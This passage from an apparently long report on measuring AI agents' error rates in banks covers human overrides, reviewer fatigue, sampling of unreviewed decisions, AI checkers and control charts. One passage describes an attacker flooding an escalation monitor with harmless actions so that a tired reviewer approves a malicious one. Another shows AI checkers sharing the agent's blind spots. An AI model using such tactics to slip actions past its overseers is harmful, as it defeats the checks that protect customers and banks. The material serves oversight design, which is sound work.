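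On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the later journal version. *Man and machine* covers 62 judges, which it describes as a small sample, so the 10% who outperformed the algorithm were only about six people.

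The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for defendants with similar risk scores and records. A bank that looked only at override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The difference seems to come from information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

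The 90% figure does not carry over to banks, because bail judges are not fraud analysts and the algorithm was a simple risk score. The method does carry over, since banks also don't know how blocked payments and declined loans would have turned out. A bank that assigns cases to analysts at random can compare the analysts in a similar way.

### What reviewers may know that the agent does not

Studies of lending are more favourable to reviewers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the borrower online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and records the reasons. The AI is a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model, and it doesn't act on its own.

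For 18,490 loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the model's terms. The loan officers did better on 57% of loans. Their average gain was only 0.2% of the loan amount, but the standard deviation was 6.2%, so many individual gains and losses were much larger. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the model's terms. Officers lent about a quarter more than the model recommended, so if smaller loans are easier to repay, the comparison overstates the officers' advantage.

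Officers' written reasons helped show where they added value. The gain over the model was about 0.5 percentage points higher when an officer noted that the borrower's family would support the loan, and the increase was nearly as large when the officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flows. The gain was 1.0 point lower when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, and 0.7 points lower when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues. These are correlations, but they are consistent with officers using real information in some cases and yielding to personal ties or pressure in others.

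In an older experiment, human judgement helped in a narrower set of cases. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sold goods on credit and used a machine-generated score to set customers' credit limits. Half, chosen at random, received a slider that let them adjust the machine's recommendation. Their customers' payments and credit scores later improved more than those of the control group's customers, but the improvement in credit risk came only from customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks and won more sales. Those adjustments were mistakes if the lender cared more about avoiding defaults than about winning sales. The same applies when a bank analyst overrides an agent to keep a valuable customer.

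*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a more recent field experiment with loan evaluators whose algorithm was already highly accurate. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of cases in which the algorithm's main reasons appeared to contradict one another. Evaluators who overrode it in those cases improved the results, but those who disagreed too often made them worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective, so they wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The override rate would have shown almost none of this improvement, because how often evaluators disagreed hardly changed.

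However, explanations did not help the fraud analysts described earlier, possibly because the analysts saw only cases where the model was unsure, and its explanations may have been less clear in those cases. *1 + 1 > 2?*, a study of a large Asian microloan company, describes the wider evidence on explanations as inconclusive.

Reason codes can help a bank find out whether its reviewers know something useful. Suppose analysts override 200 proposals, giving "spoke to customer" as the reason for 100 and "looks unusual" for the other 100. If later outcomes support 90 of the first group and 30 of the second, the calls to customers are supplying information that the agent lacks. The bank might then have the agent escalate more cases where a call would help, and ask analysts to give a more specific reason than "looks unusual".

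Reason codes are reliable only if reviewers enter them honestly and carefully. In several of the hospital studies, doctors chose "other" and left the explanation blank. A loan officer who favours someone from her hometown is unlikely to record that as the reason. Outcomes are therefore worth checking against both the code and facts the reviewer did not choose, such as the time of day or the size of the queue.

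### When more escalation tires reviewers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) argues that sending more of an error-prone agent's cases to people can, past a certain point, let more harmful actions through. This result comes from modelling, not a study of people.

Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or publishing software, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. An AI system gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was

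r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% of them by the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onward.

Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones through without review, while escalating too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions along with harmless ones. The table shows the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

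| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The levels are high because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and the scoring system handled them poorly. Safety peaked below full escalation at every capacity. Turan acknowledges that this is because the formula assumes reviewers get worse as they review more. The formula has no term for rest, and nobody fitted its numbers to real reviewers. The labels were also one person's judgement.

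Attackers can exploit the same assumption. In another simulation, with a capacity of 25, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time. One that escalated 26% always stopped it, but began to fail once the attacker added more than about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try something similar by setting off hundreds of minor alerts before making one large transfer.

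Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument, reasoning that the truth eventually comes out, so a bank can measure the agent and the reviewers against it and use whichever predicts better. That is a fair reason to prefer measurement to modelling, but an analyst can still tire, and the money may be gone before the truth emerges. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of such tiring at real lenders, where officers' gains over the model were about 0.2 percentage points lower during the busiest hours of the day and 0.4 points lower around national holidays. They treat both as signs of mental fatigue, though busy hours may also bring different borrowers.

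Fatigue also undermines the correction formula, because d falls as the workload grows. If an agent is wrong on 10% of the cases it escalates, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct decisions, they override 9.8% of cases. Suppose the bank then doubles the number of escalations, and the tired reviewers catch only 50% of errors. The override rate drops to 6.8%, even if the agent is still wrong on 10% of escalated cases. An analyst who used the old value of d would conclude that the error rate had fallen to about 6.2%, and might take this as proof that the extra escalations were working. To avoid this, the bank should measure d again whenever the workload changes, with seeded cases spread across the whole shift so that some reach tired reviewers.

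## Estimating errors in decisions nobody reviewed

Seeded cases and second reviews measure how well people check the decisions they see, but people may never see most of an agent's decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues studied fraud analysts at an online merchant that approved 82.1% of card transactions and rejected another 3.2% based on a risk score alone, apart from a few that other rules sent for review. People can override such decisions only if they look for errors among them.

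### Random checks

Checking a random sample of autonomous decisions is the simplest way to estimate their error rate and needs the fewest assumptions. Software should draw the sample from the log, because an analyst who picks cases by hand will tend to pick the interesting ones.

A sample from a good agent will often contain no errors, which doesn't prove that the agent makes none. If its true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

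p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. A run of 300 clean checks therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks, which would cost £24,000 at the £8 a review assumed earlier.

If the sample contains one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the bank would need roughly 4,700 checks to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. An agent also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that is wrong on 0.05% of decisions, half the limit, would make no errors in a sample of 3,000 only 22% of the time. Finding an error or two is therefore weak evidence that an agent has exceeded 0.1%.

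The upper bound applies to the average error rate across all types of decision sampled. If payments to new payees make up 1% of decisions, 3,000 random checks will include about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10% for such payments. The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, an upper bound of 0.1% becomes about 0.17%. If the bank changes the agent's model or instructions during the sampling period, the earlier checks measure only the old version's error rate.

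### Checking doubtful cases more often

Suppose an agent releases 20,000 held payments on its own in a month, and the bank can check 1,000 of them. The bank can learn more from those 1,000 checks by dividing the payments into groups, or strata, and sampling the riskier groups more heavily. It must then reweight the results, because the riskier groups are overrepresented in the sample.

| | Confidence of 98% or more | Confidence below 98% |
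|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Checked | 500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 2 (0.4%) | 40 (8%) |
| Decisions that each check represents | 36 | 4 |
| Estimated errors | 72 | 160 |

The estimated total is 232 errors, or about 1.2% of the 20,000 decisions. Without reweighting, a bank would divide 42 errors by 1,000 checks and report an error rate of 4.2%.

The gain in precision is modest for the overall rate. The 95% margin of error is about 0.55 percentage points either way, compared with 0.66 for a plain random sample of 1,000. The gain is much larger for the doubtful payments, where the margin is 2.4 points, compared with 5.3 for a plain random sample, because that sample would include only about 100 of them.

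Putting too many of the checks on doubtful payments can make the overall estimate less precise. With 900 checks on the doubtful payments and 100 on the rest, the margin of error for the overall rate would double to about 1.1 points, which is worse than with no stratification. A single error among the 100 checks would add 180 to the estimated total of errors.

The same arithmetic works for groups based on value. A bank might check every autonomous payment above a certain amount and a sample of the smaller ones. Each large payment then represents only itself in the estimate.

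The bank can't skip a group entirely, because weighting can't produce an estimate for a group with no checked cases. Insurers often make a similar mistake. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that they typically investigate the claims that look most suspicious, which can give them a wrong picture of what fraud looks like. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to how likely each one is to be fraudulent, so that ordinary-looking claims sometimes get investigated too. For an AI agent, the ordinary-looking cases include wrong decisions that it made with confidence.

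### Waiting for outcomes

Some errors come to light without a review, such as when a customer disputes a payment, a borrower stops paying, or an investigator on another case finds that an alert the agent dismissed was sound. Data on these outcomes takes little work to collect and doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but it arrives late and covers only some kinds of error.

| Outcome | Typical delay | Errors it misses |
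|---|---|---|
| Card dispute or chargeback | Days to weeks, sometimes months | Frauds the customer never notices; genuine payments the agent blocked |
| Complaint | Whenever the customer notices and objects | Harm to people who don't complain |
| Loan default | Months after the decision | Good borrowers the agent turned away |
| Investigator's finding | As long as the investigation takes | Cases nobody opened |

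*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and its outcome. In card fraud, customers usually report unauthorised charges within days or weeks. With operational delays, however, confirming a problem the bank already suspects can take six months or longer.

Part of the wait comes from card-scheme rules. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024), documentation for dispute-handling software, lists a limit of 120 days for several kinds of fraud dispute. When a merchant fails and the goods never arrive, the 120 days run from the last date the customer expected them, according to Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language*. A customer could therefore dispute a payment for a holiday many months after making it.

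A bank has to decide how long to wait for reports before it counts errors. A shorter wait gives an earlier estimate but misses more late reports. An example in Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, allows 60 days for disputes to come in.

The bank can partly correct for reports that haven't arrived. If 60% of fraud reports in past months came within 30 days of the payment, and 90 reports about September's payments came within 30 days, the eventual total for September is probably about 150. This works only while the pattern of delay is stable, so the bank needs to keep measuring it. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on payment-risk models, tabulates the share of labels that arrived within 30, 60, 90 and 120 days for payments made in April and May 2026. It leaves out labels that had not arrived by October, which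 makes the delays look a little shorter than they are.

Delay alone does not bias the estimated error rate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that the estimate is merely out of date if neither the agent's decision nor the true answer affects which outcomes arrive or when. But an out-of-date estimate can still reduce the share of decisions that a system is allowed to automate. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a system that may decide fraud cases automatically only while recent audits show that this is safe. On a public set of cryptocurrency transactions, with 20% of cases audited, the system could automate 75.3% of decisions when audit results were immediate and 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late.

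Outcomes are least useful for finding errors in anti-money-laundering work. A fraud has a victim who may notice it, but when an agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, there may never be a complaint, a dispute or any other sign of the error.

### Blocked payments and declined loans

A bank never learns how a payment its agent blocked would have turned out, just as a lender never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). A bank that relies on outcomes will therefore notice much sooner when its agent is too lenient than when it is too strict.

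*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses 9,780 consumer credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted, a rate of 4.2%. There is no repayment record for the other 5,780, so the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if none of those would have defaulted, to 61%, if all of them would have. The bank declined the applicants it thought riskiest, so the true rate is surely above 1.7%, but the paper concludes that the data cannot identify the correction a statistical method would need to make.

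More data of the same kind would not help. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, proves that a risk can stay uncertain even with unlimited records if the same decisions keep hiding the same outcomes. One way forward is to state an assumption openly and see what follows. Mansouri limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases that look alike on paper. If p is the observed rate and the hidden odds are at most Γ times as high, the hidden rate can be no more than

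Γp ÷ (1 − p + Γp).

If the declined German applicants were no safer than the accepted ones and had at most five times their odds of default, the default rate would be between 4.2% and 18% for the declined applicants and between 4.2% and 12% for all applicants. For simplicity, this calculation treats all the German applicants as alike. A reader who thinks five is too low can use another number.

The other method is to uncover some of the hidden outcomes. Manapat describes letting through a small random share of the payments the model would block. In his invented example, the model scores a million payments and would block 100,000. Stripe lets 5% of those through, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 payments, so the model's blocks cover about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds occur among the payments the model allowed, so it catches 80,000 of 90,000,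 or 89%. About 20% of the payments it would block are genuine, which could not be calculated from chargebacks alone.

Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the blocking threshold and very few with extreme scores, then weighting each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. This costs less because the payments most likely to be fraudulent rarely go through, and it gives more information about cases where the model's prediction is least certain.

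Few banks could copy this directly. Releasing a payment to a sanctioned person would be unlawful, and a customer could lose her savings to a test. A bank can instead investigate a random sample of blocked payments by ringing the customer or examining the payee. If it can investigate only a few, it should choose them carefully. Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid some of the results and then recovered about 16% of the hidden ones. Recovering results that were both uncertain and important for the largest losses removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about those losses, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random.

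### Testing below the line

Banks dealt with unreviewed cases in anti-money-laundering work long before they had AI agents. A transaction-monitoring system raises an alert when activity crosses a threshold, and nobody reviews activity below it. In *below-the-line testing*, investigators review a sample of cases just below the threshold to see whether it is too high. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, lists testing above and below the line among the methods banks commonly use to set thresholds.

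FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, describes the best-documented case in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring system and, between 2007 and 2012, tested samples from just below the limits. In November 2011, its staff found that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, the formal notice that American banks must send to the authorities. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

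A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that the bank had missed more than $318 million in suspicious activity by suppressing alerts, and the bank filed 1,528 reports late. FinCEN concluded that the bank had kept the caps because they let it employ fewer investigators. A bank that sets its agent's escalation rate by how many cases its staff can handle could miss suspicious activity in the same way. It may have to limit escalations for a while, but it still needs to sample the cases the agent doesn't escalate.

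For an agent, the line is the threshold, such as a confidence level or an amount, that separates the cases it escalates from those it handles alone. Checking decisions that fall just on the autonomous side of the line, as described earlier for confidence thresholds, reveals little about decisions far from it. In those, an agent may be confidently wrong, or a launderer may have kept each payment small enough to look ordinary. A bank can cover these decisions by also reviewing a smaller random sample of all autonomous decisions.

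One bank in the HKMA review used a machine-learning model to score each money-laundering alert. Staff reviewed the high-risk alerts, and the system dismissed the low-risk ones automatically, subject to sample checks. The bank tracked the percentage of alerts that the system wrongly dismissed, which is the error rate of its autonomous decisions, but the review does not give the figure.

### Running the agent alongside staff

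Before letting an agent act, a bank can run it in parallel with its staff. The agent logs what it would do on real cases, while analysts who can't see its proposals make the actual decisions, so every case has two independent answers.

Suppose the agent and the analysts handle the same 2,000 alerts and agree on 1,900. A senior analyst examines the 100 disagreements and finds the agent wrong in 60 and the analysts wrong in 40. The agent's error rate is then at least 3%, but both may also have made the same mistake on some of the alerts where they agreed. If a check of 200 of those alerts finds 2 errors, the 1,900 probably contain about 19, and the agent's error rate is nearer 4%. A bank that examined only the disagreements would miss about a quarter of the agent's errors.

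Parallel running also lets the bank measure how often the agent is too strict, which is hard to do later. When the analyst releases a payment that the agent would have blocked, the bank can see whether it was fraudulent. Once the agent controls the decision, it blocks these payments and the bank loses that evidence. Even during parallel running, if the analyst blocks a payment that the agent would have released, the bank doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent.

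The bank should therefore run the trial long enough to collect outcomes as well as decisions. If disputes take 60 days to arrive, the bank can't fully score a four-week trial until roughly two months after it ends.

Some faults will not show up before launch, while the agent only logs what it would do. It never sends the wrong message to a customer or triggers a payment twice after a system times out, and fraudsters have no reason yet to look for its weaknesses. After launch, the bank can continue the comparison on a small scale by randomly sending perhaps 1% of cases to analysts who decide without seeing the agent's answer.

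### Using a second model as a checker

People can check only a small fraction of an agent's work, while a second AI model could read all of it. In its June draft, the FSB expects banks to need such help as they deploy more AI, with automated alerts that people then act on. Some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are themselves experimenting with "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

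The checker will make mistakes too, so the share of decisions it marks as wrong is not the agent's error rate. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects the share by using a small sample that people have also judged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

estimated error rate = share the checker marks wrong − (checker's share − people's share, in the sample both judged).

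Suppose the checker reads 20,000 autonomous decisions and marks 2.5% as wrong. People and the checker both judge another 500 decisions, chosen at random. People find 10 errors, or 2%. The checker marks 9 of those errors and 3 correct decisions as wrong, for a total of 12, or 2.4%. It overstates the error rate in the sample by 0.4 percentage points, so subtracting that from 2.5% gives a corrected estimate of 2.1%.

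The 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the bank had used only the 500 human checks. To get the same margin without the checker, people would have had to review about 1,100 decisions.

The gain in precision depends on how often the checker and the people disagree. Here they disagreed on 4 of the 500 decisions. If the checker had missed 2 of the 10 errors and wrongly marked 8 correct decisions, they would have disagreed on 10, as many as there were errors, and the checker would not have made the estimate any more precise. The rarer the errors, the more accurate the checker must be. For an agent that is wrong on 0.1% of decisions, a checker that wrongly marks 1% of correct ones would make this estimate less precise than the human checks alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that avoids most of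 this loss by giving a poor checker little or no weight.

That paper also cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the method performs poorly with very few human-labelled examples, and the paper's software requires at least 15. Fifteen would be far too few for a bank. If an agent is wrong on 2% of its decisions, a sample of 15 will contain no errors about 74% of the time.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

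A checker is most useful when its mistakes differ from the agent's. Suppose an agent makes 400 errors in a month. A checker that misses 20% of them leaves 80 undetected. But if both misjudge a new kind of scam, for example, the checker might miss 70% and leave 280.

Language models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself. The effect was greatest for models from the judge's own provider. Judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, so a bank that upgraded its agent but kept the old checker might see the apparent error rate rise.

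Buying the checker from another supplier may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Adding more judges can also create false confidence. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, the difference between two systems was statistically significant when each judge's vote counted as independent evidence, but not when the analysis allowed for correlated votes. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that both kinds were wrong in the same places.

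Errors shared by the agent and the checker do not bias the corrected error rate, because human reviewers measure how many errors the checker misses in a sample. These errors make the estimate less precise, however, and the bank cannot find the individual decisions they affect. The correction also assumes the reviewers are right, so a mistake that the agent, the checker and the reviewers all make goes undetected.

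The examples in a checker's instructions can introduce errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a model that judged answers to questions about videos. When most of its examples showed an accepted answer, the model accepted far more answers than people did and inflated measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points. Examples weighted toward rejection had no comparable effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the model remained unreliable on individual answers. A bank could easily include too many accepted examples by taking them from its past decisions, most of which will have been correct.

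Tests of such checkers on bank cases are scarce. The closest recent evidence is *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), in which language models reviewed 16,140 transactions from a live payment stream for fraud. The models did not check another agent's decisions, but a checker for a fraud agent would need the same skill. Tan did the work as an intern at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The paper reports results only as percentage-point differences from a conventional fraud model. Precision here is the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds blocked.

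| Model | Precision, current payment only | Recall, current payment only | Precision, with customer history | Recall, with customer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −18.5 | −4.0 | −11.8 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −19.2 | −7.1 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −8.0 | −21.6 | −0.9 | +5.0 |

All three models did worse than the conventional one when they saw only the payment. When they also saw recent history, two of them came close to the conventional model's recall or slightly exceeded it. They still caught a share of the money lost to fraud that was 7.6 to 15.3 points smaller, so they tended to miss the larger frauds. History also helped only with customers who had earlier transactions. For customers with at least three, Claude Sonnet 4.6's precision was 21.2 points above the conventional model's, though across all customers it was slightly below. A checker that reads only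 the agent's summary of a case would probably do poorly, and one with the full file may still be weak on new customers.

Ordinary code can find many of an agent's errors without a language model. Szpruch and colleagues recommend it where a rule or a number settles the matter. They argue that language-model checkers judge whether an output seems reasonable, and so pass fluent answers that are wrong. A short program can check, for every autonomous decision, whether the payment was within the agent's limit, whether the payee was on a sanctions list, and whether two matched records show the same amount. It won't detect that a fraudster has coached a customer to say yes, but its results don't depend on how well an explanation is written.

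## Setting limits and detecting a change in time

Once a bank can estimate its agent's error rate, it has to decide how large a rise should trigger an investigation. If the limit is too low, staff will spend their time investigating chance variation, but if it is too high, the agent may make hundreds of extra mistakes before anyone looks.

### Choosing a baseline

The limit depends on a baseline, the rate the bank expects when nothing has changed. The model, its instructions, the approval limits and the reviewers' standards should all stay the same during the baseline period, which should include both busy and quiet days. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, suggests collecting two to four weeks of data. At 100 checks per working day, that gives 1,000 to 2,000 checks. If 4% of them reveal an error, the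 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way with 1,000 checks and 0.9 with 2,000.

An error of that size in the baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. The control chart worked out below, which uses a 4% baseline, produces a false alarm about once every 146 days if that baseline is right, but about once every 35 days if the agent's true rate was 5% all along.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) proposes a method that doesn't need a known baseline failure rate. It splits the sequence of checked decisions at every possible point and tests whether failures are more common after the split than before it. If the strongest result passes a threshold, the method raises an alarm and gives that split as the likely date of the change, which a bank could compare with the date of a vendor's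 update. In simulations it did about as well as the best standard method, which was given the rates before and after the change. When failures are rare, it raises alarms less often than it should. A version set to give a false alarm every 500 observations gave one every 622 at a 5% failure rate and every 971 at 1%.

AWS also recommends updating the baseline regularly, weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. Updating helps because an old baseline will eventually make every day look abnormal, but it can also hide a slow decline in performance. If the error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, it will double from 4% to 8% in 20 weeks without ever being far above the previous week's figure. A bank that updates its baseline should also keep the original and compare new results with both.

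A stable rate can also be too high. An agent that is wrong on 7% of its decisions every week will never set off an alarm based on a 7% baseline, even if the costs justify no more than 5%.

### A control chart for the error rate

A control chart plots each day's rate against a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the baseline. For an error rate with baseline p and n checks a day, the upper limit is

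p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With a baseline of 4% and 100 checks a day, the standard deviation is about 1.96 percentage points, and a limit three standard deviations above the baseline is 9.9%. Ten or more errors in a day therefore trigger an alarm. If the true rate stays at 4%, this happens by chance on about 0.7% of days, or once every 146 days on average. If daily counts followed a symmetrical bell curve, the same limit would give a false alarm about every 740 days, but counts of rare errors are skewed towards high values.

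Suppose the agent closes 1,000 alerts a day, analysts check a random 100 of them the same day, and the error rate doubles overnight to 8%. Each day's sample has only a 28% chance of reaching the ten errors that trigger an alarm, so detection takes 3.6 days on average. One time in five it takes more than five days. At 80 wrong closures a day, the agent makes an average of about 290 before the alarm, half of which it would have made at the old error rate.

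Any delay in judging the decisions adds to this. If analysts are two days behind with their checks, the agent makes another 160 wrong closures. If the bank has no checks and relies on customer disputes that take 60 days to arrive, the agent makes another 4,800.

The escalation rate can reveal a change sooner because it includes every case and requires no review. With 1,000 cases a day and a baseline of 8%, the limits are 5.4% and 10.6%, so a fall to 4% would almost certainly cross the lower limit on the first day. However, such a fall has several possible explanations, only some of which are bad.

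### Weighing false alarms against delay

A bank can use the costs of false alarms and missed errors to help choose the limit. Suppose a false alarm costs £3,000 in staff time, each extra wrong closure costs £50, and the error rate doubles once a year. Each day of delay in detecting the change costs £2,000, because there are 40 extra errors a day. Over a year of 250 working days, a limit of nine errors costs about £19,200, ten costs £12,300 and eleven costs £13,100, so ten is the best choice. If a wrong closure cost £10, eleven would be better.

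The average time between false alarms can be a misleading guide to how often they occur. With an average of 146 days, the first false alarm comes within about 101 days half the time, and the chance of at least one in a year is 82%. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, argue that practitioners find such averages hard to use, and suggest setting limits from the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period. An example in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which describes software for monitoring hospitals, uses a 5% chance over a year.

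To get the chance down to 5% on the daily chart, the bank would have to raise the limit to 13 errors. It would then take an average of 18 days to detect a doubling, and the agent would make more than 1,400 wrong closures in that time.

### Adding up small shifts with a CUSUM

A control chart ignores everything before today. Three days with eight, nine and eight errors are all below the limit of ten, although together they are strong evidence that the rate has risen. A *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum, carries that evidence forward. Hubig and colleagues give the formula for outcomes that are either right or wrong:

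Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ),

where Cₜ is the running total after decision t and Wₜ is the weight for that decision. If p₀ is the baseline error rate and p₁ is the rate the bank wants to detect, the weights are

- ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) for an error
- ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) for a correct decision.

With p₀ at 4% and p₁ at 8%, an error adds 0.693 to the total and a correct decision subtracts 0.043. In round numbers, an error adds 16 points and a correct decision subtracts 1. A day with four errors therefore lowers the total by 32 points, and a day with eight raises it by 36. The total can't fall below zero, so a good month can't offset a later decline. The three days with eight, nine and eight errors would bring the total to at least 125.

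The bank then needs an alarm level, which Hubig and colleagues find by simulation. They generate many sequences at the baseline rate (100,000 in their study) and record the highest total each one reaches. To allow a 5% chance of a false alarm, they choose the level that only 5% of the sequences exceed.

The table compares daily limits with CUSUM levels for the same agent, calculated using the rounded weights. The last column shows how many wrong closures the agent makes, on average, after its error rate doubles and before the alarm.

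| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average delay if the rate rises to 6% | Average delay if it rises to 8% | Wrong closures before the alarm, at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more errors in a day | About 80% | 13 days | 3.6 days | 290 |
| CUSUM reaches 114 points | About 80% | 8 days | 2.7 days | 210 |
| 13 or more errors in a day | About 5% | 145 days | 18 days | 1,430 |
| CUSUM reaches 191 points | About 5% | 21 days | 4.8 days | 380 |

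The CUSUM's speed advantage is slight when the bank tolerates frequent false alarms, but much larger when the bank wants few of them or when the rise is small. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, that a CUSUM has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate, but only for the size of shift it is designed to detect. A CUSUM designed for small shifts reacts slowly to large ones. A bank could run both a CUSUM and a daily count chart, since the daily count is easier to explain to staff than a CUSUM total, which has no obvious meaning by itself.

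Both charts are slow to detect a change when errors are rare. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* used the method to track the rate of newborn babies in poor condition. For one group of mothers, the chart took an average of 710 births to detect a rise from 0.6% to 0.9%, with a false alarm about every 1,730 births. At 100 checks a day, a bank would take about seven days on average to detect the same rise in its error rate and would have a false alarm about every 17 days.

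### When one fault causes many errors

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but an agent's errors often share a cause. If a supplier renames a data field, the agent may get every affected case wrong in the same way.

Survey statisticians measure the effect of such clustering with the *design effect*, which is the factor by which it increases the variance of a rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

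where m is the number of checks that share a cause and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose all 100 checks on a given day share the same model version, data feeds and current fraud patterns, and ρ is just 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98. The standard deviation is then 1.7 times as large as before, and the correct three-sigma limit is about 14%, not 9.9%. A bank that kept the old limit would have many more false alarms than it planned for.

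Checking more cases on the same day does little to fix this. The 100 correlated checks give as much information about the underlying rate as 34 independent ones, 1,000 would give only as much as 48, and no number of checks on a single day could give more than 50 independent ones would. Spreading checks over more days works better but delays the alarm.

A bank can estimate the design effect from its own records. In a stable period with 100 checks a day and a 4% error rate, the daily error count would have a variance of about 3.8 if errors were independent. An observed variance of 11 would suggest a design effect of nearly 3.

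A single fault can also have little effect on the overall error rate. If the agent gets every alert of one type wrong, and that type makes up 2% of its work, the overall error rate rises from 4% to about 5.9%. The daily chart takes about two weeks to raise an alarm, and by then the agent has made about 280 errors of the same kind. An analyst would see the fault much sooner, because the sample would contain at least two of these errors on about six days in ten. The bank should let analysts report a repeated fault without waiting for the chart.

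### Changes in case mix

The error rate may also rise because the cases are harder. The earlier agent was wrong on 11% of hard alerts and 1% of easy ones, so if a larger share of alerts were hard, an ordinary chart would raise an alarm even though the agent had not changed.

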